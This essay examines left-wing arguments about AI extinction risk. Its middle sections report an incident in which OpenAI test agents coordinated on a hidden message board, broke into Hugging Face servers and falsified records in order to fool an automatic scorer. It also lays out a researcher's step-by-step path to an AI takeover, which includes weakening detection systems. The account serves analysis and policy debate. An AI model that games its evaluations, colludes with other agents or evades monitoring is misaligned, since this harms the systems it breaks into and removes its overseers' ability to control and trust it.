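Lovely gave two examples of AI systems that behaved in ways nobody wanted: a program that deleted the list it was supposed to sort, and a model that surprised a researcher by "playing dead" in safety tests. He linked both to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection. The sorting program was scored on having no numbers out of order, and an empty list has none. In the other case, a researcher was screening out digital organisms that copied themselves too fast, and the organisms evolved to stop copying whenever they were in the screening environment.

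Neither case involved a language model, and the screening was unrelated to safety in Lovely's sense. The examples show that a process that selects for a score will find loopholes in it, but neither involved a system that made a plan. Lovely also reported that Amodei seemed at that time to agree with the skeptics that existing systems had no worrying degree of agency.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

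In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in breaking into software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with one task and each supposedly cut off from the internet and the other agents. It had turned off the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do.

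On July 16 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system had broken into its servers, but it did not know whose system it was. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19, eight days after the break-in began, and publicly took responsibility on July 21.

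OpenAI later published a technical report on the damage. Its agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level control of one connected group of machines, downloaded four private code repositories and attacked one other service. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. Its staff had missed earlier signs. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. When a monitoring tool raised an alarm about ExploitGym agents on June 27, the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

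OpenAI also invited in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. One agent started the board after it got stuck on an impossible task. It later handed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent assigned work to hundreds of others.

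Much of this was due to impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

The two reports differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that they were looking for the solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the right answer for any task. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary under the same title, says they had it within four hours of the board's start. But the agents assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got the answer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. A smaller number were looking for solutions. As far as the investigators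 know, OpenAI had never installed such a check.

The investigators' account of the motive is probably the better one, because it is based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. But they had only six days, and they could not run the internal model that did most of the damage. OpenAI set the dates and the questions and could redact what they wrote. The investigators also relied on AI to read the transcripts. Commenters on the LessWrong forum post *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken a small part in the attack, did most of this reading. In one case an AI reader failed to make clear that an agent had plainly deceived people.

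One incident also doesn't show how often this happens. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens of other incidents that METR has documented across all the major AI companies, but not the total number of runs they came from. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs, so at most 16 percent of its runs included one. In OpenAI's test, fewer than one agent in ten used the message board. These rates come from different tests and can't be compared, but in both tests most runs went as intended.

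### How left-wing articles reported it

Phillips and an opinion writer at Common Dreams, a progressive news site, use the intrusion to persuade left-wing readers that the danger is real. They describe the main event correctly, but some of their details don't match the two reports.

| What the article claims | What OpenAI or the investigators found |
|---|---|
| Phillips: a swarm of roughly 1,200 agents hacked Hugging Face | About 1,200 used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack |
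| Phillips: the agents tried to cover their tracks | They tried to falsify records to fool the automatic scorer, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive people |
| Common Dreams: more than 100,000 messages | More than 70,000 messages and files on the main board between July 8 and 13 |
| Common Dreams: agents broke into several companies | Agents attacked Hugging Face and one other service, and used other people's credentials at further ones |
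| Common Dreams: agents made "myriad copies of themselves" | OpenAI launched the agents, as part of its test |
| Common Dreams: no one noticed | OpenAI's staff saw warning signs in June and early July, but missed the July attack until it was over |

The message count may not be a mistake, since agents had other boards and had been using them since May. The claim about copying matters more, because an AI copying itself beyond its owner's control is an important step in many extinction stories, and a reader of Common Dreams would think it had already happened. The mainstream press made errors too. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) wrongly reported "thousands" of agents on the board.

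Phillips's remark about covering tracks is partly right. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained false entries, all small and easy to spot, and the investigators could not rule out tampering after July 13. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, notes that the same techniques would alter the records people read, regardless of whom the agents meant to fool.

### Seymour's argument that a model has no goals

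Seymour starts with the theory he wants to refute, which he traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to this theory, a system can become very capable without acquiring good goals, and training may leave it with a goal its makers never intended. It would then have reason to hide that goal, avoid being switched off and gather resources, because these help with almost any goal. His reply in Jacobin has five steps.

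1. A language model is a fixed function, which turns an input into an output whenever someone uses it. It has no inner life, and it does not persist between uses.

2. Any goal in it is therefore the purpose of the people who designed it, as with a thermostat.

3. Researchers may still talk about a model's goals, because doing so helps them predict what it will do in the situations they have tested. Seymour calls this adopting the "intentional stance", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

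4. A goal in that sense is only a name for a regular pattern in the outputs, and a name for a pattern doesn't cause anything.

5. The extinction story needs goals that do cause things, and that can give rise to new goals such as self-preservation. It gets them by treating the observer's description as a force inside the machine.

This is a better argument than the charge that the warnings are a sales pitch, because it concerns the machines and not the people who warn about them. But its first step describes a model on its own, and the companies now sell agents, which developers make by running a model in a loop, feeding its outputs back in and connecting it to tools. The function stays fixed, but the growing record of what it has done changes what it does next. At OpenAI, agents passed that record to one another through the message board, so a project could continue after the agent that began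 it had stopped. Cotra describes research projects that lasted several agent "lifetimes". So the system as a whole had the persistence that Seymour says a model lacks.

The agents also formed further goals, which Seymour says an ascribed goal can't produce. OpenAI gave them exercises to solve, and some of them went on to pursue aims nobody had assigned. They looked for ways to make a false solution appear genuine, then for information about the scorer, and then for a way into a company that might hold that information. Seymour could answer that this too was just a regularity, and OpenAI's findings would partly support him, because they suggest that training had made the behavior likely. During training, models earned rewards when they got around obstacles in unintended ways, and they did this more often as training went on.

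But all of that is compatible with the extinction argument. If training produces a strong tendency to get the score by any available means, people have reason to fear the tendency whether or not anyone calls it a goal. A thermostat set too high will overheat a house without wanting anything, and its setting explains the heat. The writer at Common Dreams likewise says the July events do not prove that AI is conscious or evil, and adds, "No such claim is necessary."

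What happens inside the machine still matters for prediction, because observers have seen the tendency only in particular conditions, and extinction would require it to hold in very different ones. The agents in July pursued a narrow aim in a test where they were told to hack, with impossible tasks and no safeguards. When OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public products, attempts to break into infrastructure could fall to less than a hundredth of their earlier rate. Under those instructions, a machine with a lasting aim of its own might behave well and return to its aim later, while one with only a trained habit might simply behave well. The July incident can't be used to distinguish these two cases, and neither could any test that looks only at behavior over a short time.

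The agents did not fully fit Bostrom's theory either. It predicts that almost any goal will give a system a reason to keep itself running. Some agents instead agreed to end their own runs early, and risk failing their tasks, so that others could learn how the scorer worked. Cotra found that they were often keen to help the group even when their own tasks did not benefit. Seymour can count this as a failed prediction. Someone who fears AI can say that the group persisted, and that a group is harder to stop than a single agent trying to keep itself running.

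### Bender's argument about form and meaning

Bender reaches a similar conclusion from linguistics. She distinguishes the form of language (marks on a page or sounds) from its meaning, which connects that form to things in the world. She argues that no amount of training on text alone can teach a language model meaning, because text contains only form.

She and the computational linguist Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a story about an octopus. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and begins to answer in place of one of the people. It does well with small talk. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, and Bender and Koller argue that it could not give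 useful advice.

In 2021 Bender, Gebru and two coauthors gave the idea its name in the "stochastic parrots" paper. A draft of the paper led to Gebru's departure from Google. Most of the paper concerns harms that do not depend on the philosophy, such as the environmental impact of training and the biases models learn from text. Other researchers have cited it about 8,000 times.

The phrase has had far more influence on the left than the argument behind it. Transformer collects versions from *The Nation*, *The New Republic*, *The New York Review of Books* and *n+1*, and quotes the writer Cory Doctorow calling AI a "spicy autocomplete machine". It replies that describing a mechanism accurately does not show that it is unimportant. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04 percent of the atmosphere, but it still warms the planet. Predicting the next word sounds trivial, but doing it well across millions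 of different texts may require a system to build some internal picture of what the texts describe.

The argument also fits current systems less well than it fitted those of 2020. Bender's premise is that the model trains only on text, but developers now also train models by letting them act and rewarding them for the result. An agent that runs a command gets back a result showing whether it worked. That may not be meaning in Bender's sense, but it connects the symbols to something outside the text. The connection is especially close for software, where an agent can test directly whether a password opens an account.

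Bender could still be right that these systems understand nothing. Nobody agrees on what understanding is, so the incidents can't refute her. They do show that a system doesn't need understanding to break into a company, and her argument doesn't support the conclusion some people draw from the word "parrot", that nothing serious can happen. The July events also fit a fear held by her side, the AI ethics camp, that institutions will trust faulty systems with too much. The agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken assumption. OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on July 7, two days after its staff found that earlier agents had taken control of an internal software service. It had repaired that service, but the new agents found another way through.

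### What the incidents change

The agents divided work among themselves and continued for days without direction. Skeptics had told Lovely in 2023 that they had not seen this kind of autonomy. People who worry about extinction had predicted that a capable system might cheat and conceal things to reach an ordinary target, some of them before such systems existed.

Skeptics can also point to good evidence. OpenAI asked its agents to hack, removed the safeguards, and gave many of them impossible tasks, and the agents hacked. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write his company's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. According to the LessWrong discussion, one agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to trick people. On this reading, OpenAI was negligent and its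 product behaved badly under bad conditions, which is an argument for ordinary regulation and doesn't require a theory of runaway machines.

Lovely's position is consistent with both readings. He blames companies for releasing systems they don't understand, and the June alarm is his best piece of evidence for this. The July intrusion supports his claim about carelessness more strongly than his claim about extinction.

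### How would AI kill everyone?

After the September warnings, Robinson wrote on X that he was still confused about how AI would kill literally everyone on earth. "What's the mechanism?" he asked, and suggested a robot with a secret laboratory and a deadly virus. The question is fair, and people who warn of extinction often don't address it.

Disease is the route they mention most. The Common Dreams writer notes that scientists have used AI to design complete viruses, 16 of which worked. Those viruses infect only bacteria and may help treat infections, but the worry is that similar tools could help someone make a disease that kills people. The writers also mention nuclear weapons, which an AI might seize or provoke governments into using, and electricity and water systems. In the theory that Seymour summarizes, the machine needs no robot body because it could take control of money and hire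 people.

Most of these scenarios would kill a great many people but probably not everyone. Some people would survive almost any epidemic or war unless something kept hunting them or made the planet uninhabitable. The more complete accounts therefore begin with AI systems gaining control and then causing extinction, on purpose or through indifference. AI systems could also gain control without violence, if governments and companies gave them one job after another until people could no longer take the jobs back. This scenario is closest to Lovely's argument about labor. Such a loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, so Robinson's question is harder to answer for extinction than for existential risk in general.

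Cotra describes a more concrete path from the July incident. She worked at Open Philanthropy when Lovely interviewed her, and was one of the three outside investigators at OpenAI.

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, running on the company's own computers.
2. They weaken the systems that should detect them.
3. Newer and more capable models join them.
4. The company hands more of its work, including the development of AI, to those models.
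5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on the same systems.
6. The agents use that dependence to take power.

She writes that the July incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a takeover, compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. This is her impression, and she gives no way to measure the change. The agents had not reached even the first step of a takeover as she describes it, though they had used OpenAI's computers for days without permission.

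Every step also has to happen. If each had a 50 percent chance once the one before it had happened, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 1.6 percent. At 80 percent each, the chance would be about 26 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but two people who agree about the July incident could still differ this widely about a takeover. Cotra's sequence also stops when the agents take power, so killing everyone would need at least one more step. Other routes to disaster would add to the total risk.

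The intrusion was far from any of this. The agents controlled no factory, weapon or laboratory, depended entirely on machines that OpenAI owned and paid for, and stopped when their runs ended. Lovely had argued that a dangerous AI would be too valuable to unplug, yet within weeks OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that had led the attack. That decision was easier because OpenAI had never planned to release the model. A system that ran banks and hospitals would be much harder to turn off.

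Cotra worries that the next group of agents will be harder to catch. In July the agents were trying to fool a scoring program and made little effort to hide from people, yet OpenAI took eight days to notice the attack. She isn't sure there will be another warning as clear.

### The skeptics' forecasts

Lovely's favorite example of a bad forecast is Yann LeCun's claim in January 2022 that no model trained only on text, however powerful, would ever learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. When Lovely asked ChatGPT-3.5 what would happen to the object, it immediately answered correctly.

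A more recent example from the left is *n+1*'s prediction in the fall of 2025 that AI's pace of improvement, "already slowing with the release of GPT-5, will stall." Transformer notes that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released three much stronger models within weeks. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many test results into one index, gave GPT-5 a score of 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 167 in September 2026 (*GPT-6 Astra*). That is about 16 points a year, slightly above the rate of roughly 15 that Epoch had measured since the spring of 2024 (*AI capabilities progress has sped up*). The magazine gave no date, so progress could still stall, but its forecast was wrong for the following year. Test scores can't show how useful the systems are at work, where a skeptic may fairly say the gains are smaller.

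*n+1* also predicted that the AI bubble would burst. It had not burst by early October 2026. Transformer accepts that it could, but adds that a crash would probably not end AI development. Railways and the internet both survived the crashes of companies that built them. Two other predictions are also unresolved. Bender and Hanna predict that AI will make people's jobs worse rather than replace them, and Doctorow predicts that companies will replace workers with poor AI and then lose the AI as well.

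Some of the best-known left-wing claims about AI are not testable predictions. Tyler Austin Harper of *The Atlantic* wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. No test could prove him wrong, because he could always say that the machine only appeared to understand. For the same reason, his claim gives no reassurance about what such a machine might do.

The people who fear AI should face the same test. At the end of August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden operation inside an AI company. Her forecast has a deadline, unlike *n+1*'s, but it will be hard to check because agents might have this ability without using it, or use it well enough that nobody notices.

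## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that the left should focus on the harm AI is already doing, even if AI agents are becoming dangerous. The article appeared on September 24, while people were still arguing over the warnings from Coxon and Hubinger. Marcetic thinks people should find out what happened at Hugging Face, and he accepts that rogue agents and superintelligence are worth worrying about. But he says AI is already doing immense harm because it is "flawed, error-ridden technology" that institutions are forcing into almost everything. The summary above Seymour's article in Jacobin goes further and calls extinction a "fantasy" that distracts from the real damage. Marcetic's argument is stronger because it holds up even if the risk of extinction is real.

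### Marcetic's cases

Marcetic's main example is a near-confrontation between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, reported by CNN. An analyst at a special operations command used a chatbot to help write a report on the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot falsely listed parts for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had already taken off when officials looked into the report and called the operation off. One source told CNN that AI "almost started a war". CNN blamed younger analysts who trust the technology too much and the Pentagon's rush to adopt it under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

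He also cites the American strike that killed scores of Iranian schoolgirls. According to Bloomberg, military staff fed intelligence into Maven, an AI tool from the software company Palantir, and cut the time needed to choose targets from hours to a few minutes. They assumed that Maven would catch any errors in the intelligence, but it did not. Marcetic says AI targeting was also central to Israel's destruction of Gaza.

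His case from education is weaker. He writes that 95 percent of college students now have AI do their essays and assignments, but the article he cites for that figure is about students who use AI "with" assignments, which could mean much less. He also says that graduates are emerging with worse memories and less ability to think critically. But struggling students have the most reason to use a chatbot, so weak skills may partly explain the chatbot use.

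The military cases are harder to set aside. But nobody died in the ship incident, and Marcetic gives it so much weight because a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten human survival. He treats a small chance of an enormous disaster as urgent, as Lovely does with superintelligence.

A caption in Marcetic's article says that overstating AI's abilities has also encouraged armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready, and makes people more likely to accept its mistakes. If so, extinction warnings could cause harm without distracting anyone. For example, an officer who has heard that AI may soon outwit humanity might well trust it about a ship's cargo. This is plausible, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, warns that institutions may overstate how independent AI systems are and lose sight of the people making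 the decisions. But CNN's explanation was habit and Pentagon policy, and Hegseth's enthusiasm for AI does not seem to come from people who fear it.

### The complaint about money and power

AI ethics researchers had raised a similar objection with Lovely in 2023, and it was partly about influence. Raji told Lovely that much of the animosity arises because "one side has just way more money and power than the other side", which lets it push its agenda more directly. Lovely thinks the shift in attention may hurt even more than the gap in money and power. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) and a 2018 study of algorithmic bias by Buolamwini and Gebru had won public support for the ethics camp. After ChatGPT came out, famous scientists began to talk about extinction instead.

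The safety camp earned some of this resentment. Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, wrote in 2022 that some people who work on long-term AI policy ignore or minimize the immediate harms. When CNN asked Hinton why he had not supported Gebru after Google forced her out, he said her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as machines taking over. Häggström, who says his sympathies are with the safety camp, expected each camp to tell the other to be quiet, but found that such calls come overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. This may be weak evidence of which camp is more tolerant, because people who already have money and attention have less need to ask their rivals to be quiet.

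People who call extinction talk a distraction may mean that the public stops caring about present harms, that funders move their money, or that politicians write the wrong laws. Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others.

### The public's attention

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people to test whether talk of extinction draws the public's attention from present harms. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines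 in the style of *The New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ only in content.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. If extinction talk distracts people, those who read the extinction headlines should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the difference between the two groups. The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

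| Rating of present harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in the first (*p* below 0.01) | +0.12 (*p* = 0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.14 (*p* = 0.56) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in the second (*p* = 0.37) | +0.07 (*p* = 0.71) |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 in the second (*p* = 0.051) | +0.11 (*p* = 0.67) |

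Only the −0.42 difference supports the objection that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. It is just short of statistical significance by the usual standard, and the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate more statements, found a small difference in the opposite direction. The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, but participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

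These results count against the idea that people who hear about extinction stop worrying about discrimination or lost jobs. But someone rating dangers can give both an 8, while a newspaper's front page or a union meeting has limited room. An experiment with five headlines also can't show what weeks of coverage would do. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the LessWrong forum, goes further than she did and says the distraction charge "simply is not true". The post also objects that Hoes had called the extinction scenario "sci-fi doom", which at least suggests that she was not trying to help the safety camp.

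An earlier experiment also found no sign of distraction. Häggström reports that people in Friedrich's (2023) study who had first read about AI safety concerns gave more support to action on problems in AI ethics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still treated the question as contested in September 2026. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against distraction in individuals, but says the result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and the attention of regulators.

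Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, think that extinction messages are too weak to hold the public's attention. They say people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth, and don't connect extinction to their own lives, but become more concerned when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, extinction talk can't draw much attention from present harms, but it may waste the time of campaigners who could be using a better message. They wrote ten months before the September 2026 warnings, which kept extinction in the news for weeks, and the experiments also predate those warnings.

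### Money

Funding for AI safety start-ups and nonprofits quadrupled between 2020 and 2022, reaching the $144 million that Lovely cites. He could not find an equivalent figure for AI ethics. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy alone has directed $336 million to alignment research. These figures make Raji's complaint about inequality believable.

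But unequal funding is diversion only if the money would otherwise have gone to work on AI's present harms. Open Philanthropy grew out of a charity evaluator founded by effective altruists, so it would probably have funded malaria prevention and animal welfare instead. A socialist has good reason to object if AI safety took money from people with malaria, but AI ethics groups would not have lost funding.

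Some ethics groups received more money after extinction became news. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, $1.33 million over three years. Ford's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years, so the yearly amount nearly quadrupled. Häggström also cites Grunewald (2023), who looked at several measures of money and attention and found that AI ethics gained substantially in the months after the extinction letters. Neither fact shows that the letters helped. As *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment in AI and the fear of it, and it probably drew money to the critics too.

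Competition for money is more likely within a single budget. Governments helped pay for the Alignment Project, a British-led research fund. A ministry that pays for alignment research may have less money for studying welfare algorithms. Loi and colleagues also suspect that research on extinction takes much of the money for alignment, leaving less for problems such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

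The companies also have an advantage over both camps in lobbying. Lovely reports that organizations spent about $94 million on AI lobbying in the United States in the first three months of 2023. At that rate, the year's total would be about $376 million, more than twice what the safety field received in 2022. Actual AI spending was probably lower, because American lobbying disclosures don't separate spending by subject. In the European Union, technology firms spent €113 million on lobbying in 2023.

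### Policy

The best evidence of distraction is in the details of particular rules. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to share safety test results, but only for models probably larger than any trained by then. Myers West called such thresholds a "massive carveout". Anderljung told Lovely that he wanted some regulation of current models, but thought it "a lot more politically viable" to regulate systems that did not exist yet. He may have been right about the politics, but critics fear rules like this, which cover future systems and leave today's products alone.

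Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also dealt with discrimination, privacy, fraud and jobs, so concern about extinction had not pushed those subjects out. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and those worried about extinction and those worried about present harms both lost what they had gained from it.

Loi and colleagues cite a case of influence over the agenda. Open Philanthropy funded a fellowship that placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich then became one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. The placement shows that the safety camp had access to him, but it doesn't show that he would otherwise have spent his time on biased software.

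Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, worry more about who benefits than about lost time. They argue that the executives who signed the extinction statement were asking for rules that would cement their own power. They also ask why anyone would trust governments to control future AI if those governments won't do the hard work of controlling existing AI. They want institutions that reduce present risks and can adapt to new ones. This is close to Lovely's position, although they thought in 2023 that runaway AI would need a scientific advance nobody could foresee.

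The quarrel over extinction and present harms may itself be a distraction. Arnold and Toner (2024) argue in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* that it holds back regulation. Toner was on the OpenAI board that fired Altman. A summary under the same title by CSET, her research center, quotes them as saying that the industry opposes practical controls "however motivated" while the two camps attack each other.

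### Would one rule reduce both kinds of harm?

Lovely answers the objection by saying that competitive pressure, concentrated power and a lack of accountability cause both kinds of harm. The conduct of big technology companies supports him. They have cut back their ethics teams. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control superintelligence, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company then had. Lovely told Current Affairs that OpenAI disbanded the team about a year later, and that the team reportedly never got the computing power. One of its two leaders complained as he left that safety had taken a back seat to products.

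If Lovely is right, some rule should reduce both a present harm and the risk of a catastrophe. Liability would work well for his example of a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicide, because a family can sue and a company that expects to pay damages will test its product more carefully. It would work less well for superintelligence because nobody could sue after extinction, although having to pay for smaller incidents such as the Hugging Face intrusion might make companies more careful.

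Requiring outside testing, with power to stop a product, would do better. Testers could simulate long conversations with a distressed teenager and check whether agents break out of their test environment. But a rule that applied only when a company released a product would have missed the July intrusion, which happened during OpenAI's internal testing. The rule would have to cover what companies do with models before release, which chatbot safety alone would hardly require.

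The strike on a school that Marcetic describes is a harder test, because an army that had bought AI caused the harm, and competition between AI companies doesn't explain it. If the law had required a person to check the original intelligence before any strike that relied on AI, with enough time to do it properly, staff would have had a real chance to notice the school. The rule would also slow one step in Cotra's path to a takeover, in which armed forces come to depend on AI systems. It would do nothing about AI agents hiding inside an AI company.

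States would also resist the rule. Lovely told Current Affairs that armies will be under strong pressure to remove people from such decisions when they think their adversaries are doing so, which fits his claim about competition. But he also said of Lavender, the program Israel used to generate targets in Gaza, that civilian deaths would quite possibly have risen whichever system the army used. Competition can't explain a government's willingness to kill civilians, and regulating AI would not remove that willingness.

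### Where the trade-offs remain

The harms Marcetic describes come from AI making mistakes, whereas extinction would come from AI being too capable. A more accurate chatbot would not have invented nuclear parts on the Chinese ship, but armies would trust it with more decisions, and it would be more dangerous if it pursued goals of its own. Keeping AI out of a decision reduces both dangers, but improving the AI may make extinction more likely even as it reduces mistakes.

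Regulators face a similar choice when they set size thresholds for AI models. A small, cheap model can reject a loan application or give a teenager terrible advice, but an AI takeover would probably require the most expensive models. A regulator with a hundred inspectors must divide them between the big laboratories and the banks and hospitals that use ordinary software.

Fear of catastrophe can also increase the danger of war. Lovely cites reporting that policy researchers worried about existential risk probably helped pass the 2022 American controls on chip exports to China. Those controls may slow Chinese AI, but they worsen the rivalry that made a false report about a Chinese ship so dangerous.

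Loi and colleagues doubt that the two camps can work together while one of them multiplies small chances of extinction by the lives of all future generations, because no present injustice can match the result. Lovely is open to this criticism because he also counts future generations and says that a chance of a few percent could make extinction the most important problem in the world. His 2024 article admits that there are trade-offs but gives no rule for settling them. Loi and colleagues suggest that he still has a reason to protect present rights, because human rights violations can weaken democracies, and weak democracies may be unable to cooperate against any threat to human survival, including AI.

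## How the rest of the left responded

Left-wing reactions to the extinction argument have ranged from ridicule to a bill in the US Senate. Most of the evidence is public statements by individual writers and politicians, so it shows which opinions exist on the left much better than how common they are.

### Early reactions, 2022 to 2024

When Lovely promoted his 2022 article on longtermism, which mentions the danger from AI, Nathan Robinson of *Current Affairs* replied with scorn. According to *Nathan Robinson's Primary Argument Against AI Risk*, a blog post by an opponent, Robinson dismissed the danger because it sounded like science fiction, and liked to call it a "hypothetical computer monster". The blogger answers that extreme climate change and nuclear war could be dismissed on the same grounds, and that ChatGPT would have sounded like science fiction a generation ago.

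The blogger is right that a danger can resemble fiction and still be real. But scientists can measure warming, and two cities have already suffered nuclear attacks, whereas in 2022 nobody could point to an AI that had escaped its makers' control. The blogger also exaggerates the evidence, first quoting a survey in which AI researchers put the chance of a bad outcome at 10 percent and the chance of an extremely bad one, such as extinction, at 5 percent, then later writing that the average expert sees "a 10% risk of AI wiping us out".

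Robinson took the subject much more seriously when he interviewed Lovely at length for Current Affairs in 2024. He said killer robots sounded "silly and like science fiction", but that a humanoid robot Elon Musk had demonstrated had left him very alarmed. He asked what would happen once somebody armed it and told it to exterminate a village. Robinson himself raised the argument that companies push their risks onto the public, and said leftists already knew that the profit motive creates bad incentives. His greatest near-term fear, though, was war, with people giving the orders. In September 2026 he was still asking how AI could kill everyone. The interview shows that he had stopped laughing at the subject and thought his readers should hear Lovely's case, but he never said that he accepted it.

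After his 2024 cover story came out, Lovely said he had met no serious hostility from the left. This is his own impression, and people often ignore arguments they find silly. He had complained in the article that leftists were quiet about the worst scenario, so the lack of hostility may only mean that the left stayed quiet. Some of his left-wing friends did reply that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence. One admiring reader hoped that the article's frequent references to effective altruism would not put leftists off.

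### Kagan-Kans's charge that the left ignored AI

In early 2026 Dan Kagan-Kans argued in Transformer, a publication about AI, that the left as a movement had "largely refused to engage seriously with AI". He begins with Joshua Achiam, head of mission alignment at OpenAI, who had written on X that the left had "completely abdicated their role" in discussing humanity's long-term future and would come to see this as a generational mistake. Achiam is not a neutral observer, because much of the left wants to restrain the company he works for.

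Kagan-Kans's main evidence is quotations from four magazines, including *The Nation* and *n+1*, that treat chatbots as autocomplete. He also cites remarks by individuals. Will Menaker, a host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House, responded to a discussion of advanced AI by asking what would happen if China developed time travel or warp speed first. A social media post saying that ChatGPT "autocompletes sentences" got more than 70,000 likes. When Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, said he would post less on Bluesky because talking about AI there was so fraught, a left journalist suggested chasing him "off the goddamn earth too".

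Kagan-Kans also suggests that people on the left hear mostly from skeptics because they trust universities more than companies. In his account, research on large models needs a great deal of computing power, so the researchers who expect fast progress have tended to leave universities for companies. Those who remain are more skeptical, and peer review is so slow that their papers often describe models a generation or two out of date. This explanation is plausible, but as he admits, the same sorting probably makes the companies too optimistic.

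He thinks the right has done better. He quotes *Commentary* and *American Affairs* on how capable the models are and praises the philosophical depth of *The New Atlantis*. He also cites a survey in which 44 percent of Republican political consultants used AI for work every day, compared with 28 percent of Democratic ones, though how often consultants use AI is weak evidence of what either party's thinkers believe.

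Kagan-Kans makes exceptions for general-interest outlets such as *The New Yorker* and *The New York Times*. Among socialists, he names Sanders, the policy writer Matt Bruenig, who rejects the autocomplete view, and Aaron Bastani, whose 2019 book *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* imagines machines freeing people from toil. He also thinks left-of-center politicians are doing better than intellectuals. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who was running for Congress on AI regulation, told him that constituents raised worries about AI's capabilities without being asked.

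Two readers replied under the article. One called it "deranged" for quoting several sober left-wing critiques and then describing the critics as plugging their ears. This reader listed the left's actual complaints, including false answers, extra work for employees, damage to critical thinking, environmental costs and the unpaid use of people's writing. The other, a historian, said that scholars in the humanities mostly don't doubt what the models can do, but worry that students are getting the calculator before they have learned to add. The historian agreed that some colleagues say ChatGPT gets everything wrong, but called this "cope" in the face of an enormous problem. Two comments are very little evidence, though the historian was reporting from inside the group Kagan-Kans described.

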